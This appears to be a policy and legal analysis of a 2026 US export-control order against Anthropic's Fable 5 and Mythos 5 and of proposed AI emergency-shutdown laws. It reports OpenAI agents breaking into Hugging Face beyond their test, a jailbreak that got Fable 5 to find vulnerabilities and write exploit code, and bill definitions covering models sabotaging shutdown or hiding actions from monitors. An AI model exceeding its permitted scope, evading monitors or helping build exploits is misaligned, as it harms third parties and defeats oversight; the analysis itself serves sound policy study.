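Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the findings.

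The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had raised concerns about the models with the White House. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

Participants disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official says that the administration spent hours begging the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic says that nobody begged or even asked. By this account, the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not share any details of the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls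 on latest AI models* also reports the administration's complaint that Anthropic did not take a request for fixes seriously enough. A source close to the company says in the same article that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The 90 minutes probably ran before the formal order, although Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats them as the time Anthropic had to comply with it. Fortune (2026) describes an ultimatum, then a flurry of calls, then a letter, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time.

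In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could export either model or release it to a foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. He did not describe the jailbreak. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

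The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign students, visitors and workers inside the United States, and a business customer might have had foreign staff using a single shared account. Any of these users could have put Anthropic in breach of the order. By midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

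### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, publicly made the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports him as saying that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The most persuasive part of this case is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from hacking abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely. If a jailbreak had already produced working exploit code, officials could reasonably worry that a foreign intelligence service would get much more out of it.

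Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. The company later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

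Anthropic's filters block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company says the Amazon technique reached only routine defensive work that the filters had blocked out of caution.

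Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were easy. They are weaker evidence about the technique's limits, because a method that works on simple flaws might also work on hard ones. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of flaws. It acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June.

The government has published no tests of its own. Anthropic says CAISI's staff examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of protections that its secretary had treated as inadequate. The public evidence favors Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

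Many security professionals agreed with the company. On 14 June, more than 80 executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, urged Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions. AI Village, which helped write the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that countries may regulate their companies but calls for a more transparent process. The signatories know a lot about software flaws, and many also use such models at work.

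### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, according to Freifeld of Reuters. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, citing "significant progress" and finding the safeguards good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the letter exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

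Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he based the decision on BIS's new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on security protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to The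 AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

Secondary accounts differ on how long all this took, partly because they count different things:

| Date | What happened | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Open to the public | Open to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick required licences | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted listed organisations | Still off | Open to approved US organisations |
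| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls | Legal to offer again | Legal to offer again |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Open to the public | Access restored |

The controls lasted 18 days. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 or 19 days, depending on the hour it was restored. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services may have waited longer. The approved organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts the second letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. S&P Global calls the eventual outcome a partial reversal, which fits the 26 June letter but not the 30 June letter.

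Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, alongside the process that CNAS had proposed. One of the draft's criteria is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what other tools already allow, the point on which Anthropic and the government had disagreed.

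### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

It is doubtful whether either provision covers people who use a model over the internet. They receive the model's answers, but the weights stay on the company's machines. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no software or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

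Commerce has two reasonable replies. The first is that access to a model may transfer some of its technology, because foreign laboratories can distil the model by questioning it repeatedly, as Anthropic has often complained. Harvard Law Review finds a problem with this argument in the rules on ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make the program controlled technology, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot controlled technology.

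The other reply is that a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology, for example if it contained information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But this argument would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block dangerous answers.

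The regulation that Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but his letter applied equally to a nurse in Portugal and a Russian officer. Commerce could answer that a spy can pose as an ordinary user. Spies can do that on nearly every online service, so the argument would give BIS power over much of the software industry.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the emerging technology provision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the act's interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. The act does mention, as a form of interim control, informing a person that a licence is required. A court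 would have to decide whether Commerce can send such a letter before formally identifying the technology.

The order's legal basis was strongest where it stopped Anthropic from giving foreign employees the weights. It was weakest where it stopped ordinary customers from asking the model questions, even though the reported danger came from customers.

### What a court could have done

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The government could then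 argue that the court had nothing left to decide, but Legion could defeat that argument by showing that it was likely to face the same kind of controls again.

Even a faster plaintiff would have struggled, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. People usually challenge federal agencies under that law, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency plainly exceeded its powers, but the second kind rarely succeeds. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist, because the company could not show that officials had violated a clear and specific limit in the statute.

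The export regulations also allow appeals to the under secretary who runs BIS. In this case that was Kessler, who would have had to review a letter his own boss had signed.

A separate case suggests that stronger review might have revealed a thin record behind the Fable 5 order. In February and March 2026, President Trump and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after a dispute over military uses of its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for these actions "slim". No judge examined the record behind the Fable 5 order. Judicial review was especially important there because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies'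 models with similar abilities.

### The order as an emergency tool

Speed was the order's greatest strength. Lutnick acted three days after the release, and both models were off within seven hours of his letter. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a serial number on a machine. But when a model runs as an online service, the company's own servers are an effective chokepoint. The argument is much stronger for models whose weights have been published.

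Officials may have wasted some of that speed by sharing so little of their evidence. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June the government had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the letter gave no details that would have confirmed this. Sending the report with the demand would have removed any doubt about what needed fixing, with little risk, since Anthropic was very unlikely to publicise it. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. Lutnick could have exempted them from the start, and some of them may have been among the people best able to repair the safeguards.

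The evidence justified an investigation, and perhaps restricting the affected functions for a few days, but it did not clearly justify an open-ended order against two whole models. If the law had required credible evidence of both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards, officials could probably have shown the dangerous capability from what Anthropic had published about Mythos 5. Their evidence of inadequate safeguards was a jailbreak whose known results weaker models could match. They could have learned in a day whether Fable 5 added anything to what weaker models could do by running Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

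The law was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal with the jailbreak was as dangerous as a foreign one, but the order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. If the company had checked passports, it could have complied fully while leaving the jailbreak available to every citizen and permanent resident. Providers now have a reason to check nationality, and once they do, the next order of this kind will protect the public less.

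Including Mythos 5 was the least necessary part of the order. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters, whereas Mythos 5 had already been released with looser filters to a small number of vetted partners. Lutnick took a strong defensive tool away from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems. He may have wanted to keep it from the partners' foreign staff, but two weeks later he exempted foreign staff at the approved organisations.

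Customers abroad learned that the US government could switch off an American model overnight. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. On 3 August five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials that the "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave businesses more reason to adopt open-weight models from China, according to MeriTalk. If customers do switch, an order meant to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign intelligence services will have pushed users towards models that US officials cannot restrict. The senators asked for an unclassified statement of the policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) also criticises the unclear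 standards officials use to judge a model's risk.

Lutnick never said publicly what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, although the House members had asked for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide. The company fixed the reported jailbreak, government staff tested the fix, and Lutnick withdrew the controls, which is a sensible sequence. But Anthropic also had to accept commitments about future models that were unrelated to Amazon's report. A company will agree to a great deal to get its best product back on the market, so an official with an open-ended order can obtain promises that Congress never authorised. A fixed expiry date would have weakened the pressure on Anthropic.

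Commerce could also have applied the same threshold to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that worry it and publish a control under a temporary category for newly controlled items. Defining the threshold would take longer than writing a letter, so BIS would need to do it before the next emergency.

No second letter of this kind against an AI model has become public, but the letters are confidential, so one could exist. The White House limited the release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI rather than ordering it, though Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. As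 long as developers believe him, the government may rarely need to send another letter, and courts will have few chances to decide whether the first one was legal.

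## Writing a new emergency power in the United States

By December 2026, members of Congress, California's government and Anthropic had all proposed laws for AI emergencies, so that officials would not have to adapt export law again. The proposals differ on almost every choice a drafter must make, including which developers to cover and whether a judge should act first.

### The proposals and their status

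Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists at least 11 cosponsors by early October. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January, when all pending bills lapse. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so the bill will probably return if it doesn't pass before then.

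Anthropic wrote the October industry draft that would let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" against dangerous models, but they are still writing the bill's text.

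California's proposal comes from the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which a state agency finished on 16 November with advice from outside experts. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it two days later. His press release, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), says the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. When Newsom commissioned them in September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that they could form the basis of a special session. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

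A fifth text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more detailed than any of these, with 16 pages on emergency orders alone. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of a much longer draft from June, the Great American AI Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte.

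Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override the veto.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI outline | California's report | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Frontier developers | Large developers of advanced models | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with over 10²⁶ operations |
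| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not announced | State officials | Secretary of Commerce |
| Required finding | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | "Serious and immediate danger" | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Present or impending risk on the same scale as in Anthropic's draft |
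| Court's role | Reviews afterwards | Must approve first | Not announced | Reviews afterwards | Reviews only after a second, final order |
| What officials can order | Anything proportionate, up to shutdown | A halt to release or use | A stop to dangerous models | The least restrictive measure that works | Any limit on development, release or internal use |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Not reported | Civil penalties | Not reported | Up to $10 million a day, and prison |
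| How the order ends | No end date | Not reported | Not announced | When the imminent danger has passed | After 45 days, then every 90 days unless renewed |
| State AI laws | Almost untouched | Overrides some | Keeps stronger ones | Not applicable | Overrides some |

### Which developers and models to cover

The Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it offers a model to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this exempts every new model in the calendar year of its release. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, and Homeland Security could not have restricted it until 2027. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's models, and the department could settle the matter in the rules it must write within 90 days. But Congress could fix the problem more safely by counting the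 company's total AI revenue.

Dropping the revenue test for emergency orders would be better still. Revenue tests make sense for audits and annual reports, which a small company may be unable to afford. But a developer that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from them, so a revenue test could prevent officials from stopping a model that helps people build weapons. The FRONTIER Act applies its most expensive duties only to developers above certain levels of revenue and spending, but its emergency power applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model.

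The FRONTIER Act sets its size threshold by the computing power used in training, and lets officials raise that threshold but never lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so the threshold will probably need to come down. To cover small, specialised models as well, a drafter could let the secretary name any model that tests show has one of the dangerous capabilities listed in the law.

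### Who gives the order and what they must find

Homeland Security would act through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. CISA knows how to protect networks but has little expertise in pathogens. The Commerce Department is probably the better choice because it already runs CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of AI models. But it also promotes American industry and might hesitate to act against a leading exporter.

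Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but may ignore the advice. This keeps decisions fast, but the law should require the chief tester's signed opinion to accompany every order. A judge would then have a written record if the secretary overruled the experts.

A more serious problem with the Kill Switch Act is that it was written for models that escape control and would do little about models that help people make weapons. To use the power, Homeland Security must find that an incident "has occurred", and the listed incidents are mostly cases of a model misbehaving by itself, such as sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A jailbreak that helps thousands of people with a pathogen would count only if the model's unintended conduct had already killed ten people or done $100 million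 in damage. Stealing a model's weights would not trigger the power at all.

This would be easy to fix. Elsewhere, the bill requires the department to consider graduated measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. The sponsors could move that phrase into the emergency clause and add weapons assistance and theft to the list.

Anthropic's draft would let the government act before anyone is hurt, but only if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. As Baker Botts and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describe it, the list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would not cover a model that taught people to make sarin. The FRONTIER Act includes all three types of weapon.

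The FRONTIER Act also defines urgency more broadly. A catastrophic risk counts as imminent if it is "present or impending", so officials would not have to show that an attack is near. This would make the power easier to use against biological weapons, but it makes "imminent" a weak limit, since almost any serious risk can be called present. Congress should pair such a definition with a clear standard of evidence. The bill requires only "adequate evidence", and only if the developer requests a hearing.

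The power proposed in California's report would require stronger proof but cover more situations. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence, but a serious risk of losing control of a model would be sufficient grounds, without an estimate of how many people might die.

### An agency order or a court order

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model, even if it were certain of the danger. No other agency could act instead. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy paper, which would let officials act first in such a case and go to court afterwards.

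Judges can act quickly, as in the *Progressive* case, and approval can take less than a day. But lawyers also need time to gather sworn statements and work out how to show the judge secret evidence. A day's delay probably does little harm if only three researchers know about a jailbreak, but it could be far too long if a developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights that evening.

Prior approval by a judge also protects developers less than it seems to. Most judges would probably defer to the officials, because on the first day they would hear mostly from the government, the evidence would concern virology or software flaws that few judges understand, and a mistaken refusal could lead to many deaths. The main benefit is that someone has to swear to the facts, which discourages officials from inventing them.

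Under the Kill Switch Act, an agency order takes effect immediately. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as denied if the secretary does not reply within five days. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving it, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

The FRONTIER Act delays court review much longer. Suppose the commerce secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing inside the department, which then has up to 30 days to decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the secretary replaces it with a final one. A court can examine the evidence only after the final order is issued. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, courts can hear only certain constitutional claims against it. The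 restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could repeat them under this law without a judge deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

The best arrangement is probably an agency order that takes effect immediately and lapses within about a week unless a judge extends it. California's proposal comes close, because its orders would also take effect immediately, but the developer would have to ask a court to suspend them. A small company may lack the money to do that, and a large one may not want to anger its regulator. If the order lapses automatically, the government has to go to court instead, and a company keeps its rights even if it does nothing.

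### Measures, penalties and the end of the order

Under the Kill Switch Act, developers, rather than officials, would carry out an order, and officials would then check their records or inspect their premises, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Companies would have to maintain a working means of stopping a model or cutting off particular users. A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* points out that no current federal law requires this. California would also have independent testers regularly check that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

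An order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict particular users or purposes, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, officials could let a company keep offering a model to verified hospitals and banks, or to everyone once a new filter is running. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

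The Kill Switch Act's fines of up to $20 million a day would hurt smaller companies far more than larger ones. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its model and could not pay the maximum for long. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and would earn back a day's maximum fine in three and a half hours. The FRONTIER Act's daily maximum is half as high, but anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably worry executives at a very rich company more than a fine would.

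Under the Kill Switch Act, there is also no violation if a "technical defect" caused the failure to comply and the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair it, which could spare the company $600 million in fines. The exception is reasonable for paperwork and routine tests, but it should not apply to emergency orders.

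An order under the Kill Switch Act also has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions under which officials must lift it. The company would have to persuade the secretary or a court to end it. Under the FRONTIER Act, every order must state the conditions for lifting it and, where possible, what the developer can do to meet them. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew them only with a new finding based on current facts.

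### What happens to state law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include emergency shutdowns, and the clause making the federal power exclusive limits only federal officials. California could therefore probably still create its own shutdown power, but it might lose the audits and incident reports that would help its officials decide when to use it. Anthropic's draft would override state rules in the same three areas.

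Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a related objection to the June draft. He said it would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan now proposes to override only weaker state laws, and the SAFE AI sponsors also want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Lieu says he would reject a ceiling.

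Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says Anthropic's proposal contradicts its statement in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The proposal is consistent with that statement if the draft is strong enough to count as such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

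Developers have a fair argument against giving shutdown powers to several governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California order to stop running a model would probably switch it off for the whole country, including federal agencies that use it to defend their networks. A state and the federal government could also give conflicting orders. Congress could let a state order stand for, say, 72 hours, during which the federal secretary must confirm, narrow or cancel it. States could then act when the federal government is slow to respond, but no single state could keep a model off the national market for long.

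### Testing the proposals on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test of hacking ability. They ran on a GPT model and a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill might not have covered the incident.

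The first obstacle is that an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's systems, because the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing" and that its agents were still doing the assigned test.

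If the department won that argument, it would still have to show that the agents had pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI had told them to look for advanced ways to break into systems, so it could argue that they pursued the intended goal in the wrong place. The department would probably have the better case, since nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on another company. However, the act might not cover the unreleased model, because it earned no revenue and no customer could use it.

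| Proposal | Would it have covered the breach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | The exception for tests, and the requirement that others can use the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably not | Escape from control counts, but officials would have had to show an imminent risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SAFE AI outline | Unknown | Jacobs wants the law to deal with models that escape tests and hack companies, but there is no text |
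| California's report | Probably | A serious risk of losing control is enough |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguable | It covers internal use and has no exception for tests, but the risk must be catastrophic |

The tests in Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act depend on what could happen next, so the actual damage does not settle whether they are met. Officials could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital or a power company. A court would want evidence that the agents were likely to do so, and the government would have had little evidence of that on the day OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers. California's test would have been much easier to meet, and Newsom had specifically asked in his September order for a definition of incidents that includes this breach.

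An emergency power should cover such cases, because a breach that does limited damage can be the best warning of a worse one. Congress could keep an exception for tests but limit it to incidents that stay inside the test environment. Without that limit, a company would have a reason to call its riskiest work a test. The exception is worth keeping because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and few would run such experiments if each success could bring a federal order.

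### How officials could abuse the power

A government that can switch off a company's main product can threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as punishing a critic, helping a competitor or demanding favours. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026 shows how this could happen.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, according to Terms.Law's *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (2026), which also reports a threat to use the Defense Production Act. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* notes that one of Anthropic's concerns was that AI is not yet reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. The two sides did not agree, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported.

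The law behind the designation lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because an adversary might sabotage those systems or spy through them. Anthropic was an American company in a dispute over contract terms. According to Terms.Law, the designation meant any company doing business with the military would have to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in military contracts.

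In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation while the case continued, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Regulation News*. The ruling on the government's "slim" record came later. The law already required a written determination, a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and notice to Congress. These requirements did not prevent the designation, which a lawsuit stopped after about a month.

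An emergency power over models would be more powerful than the designation, because an emergency order can take away all of a company's customers, while the designation threatened Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors. The FRONTIER Act would make it hard for a company to repeat what Anthropic did in court, because it postpones most claims until there is a final order. Its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the section itself or to the secretary's authority, but a judge might decide that it doesn't cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions. Congress should state that the exception covers such claims.

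Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to prevent abuse by forbidding the government to use other laws instead of the new power. Otherwise, officials could avoid the new power's safeguards by using an older law with weaker ones. But the FRONTIER Act's prohibition applies only when officials act because of imminent catastrophic risk. The order against Fable 5 cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model, and the designation rested on supply chain risk. An official could therefore avoid the prohibition by giving another reason, unless judges were willing to examine whether that reason was the real one. Anthropic's draft seems broader, since it bars every other agency from suspending a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* But a rule that broad could also stop the government from enforcing ordinary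 export controls against a foreign army.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use them, what they would shut off and when their use is justified. This criticism fits the SAFE AI announcement well and the Kill Switch Act in part. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which names the official, defines the models and lists the harms. However, precise wording would not have prevented the designation of Anthropic. Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development to pause. An official could therefore gain public approval by shutting down a model even if it was not dangerous, which is another reason not to rely on public opinion to prevent abuse.

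### Protections and what they cost in speed

The objection that protections slow an emergency order depends on when they apply. Most can apply after the order takes effect, so they add work for officials without leaving the danger unaddressed for longer.

| Protection | Delay before the order takes effect | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | An hour or two for a one-page statement | Staff time for the full version |
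| Expiry date | None | The order may lapse while the danger continues |
| Review by a judge | None if afterwards, perhaps a day if beforehand | The judge may free a dangerous model by mistake |
| Report to Congress | None | Details may leak |
| Compensation | None by rule, but officials may hesitate | Public money |

Written reasons make it harder for the government to change its explanation later, and the developer can use them to see what to fix. The Cato Institute criticised the government for forcing Anthropic's models offline in June without a public explanation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis, while a final order needs a full statement of the facts. The secretary must publish final orders but may remove sensitive details. The Act does not require publication of provisional orders, so the public might never learn why a model had disappeared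 for 45 days. A short public notice would take little effort and need not explain how the jailbreak works.

An expiry date makes the government justify each extension of an order that would otherwise keep the company shut until somebody acted. But an order may then lapse because an office is busy or has no leader. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge extend an order for a few days if testers need more time, but it should not allow automatic renewals.

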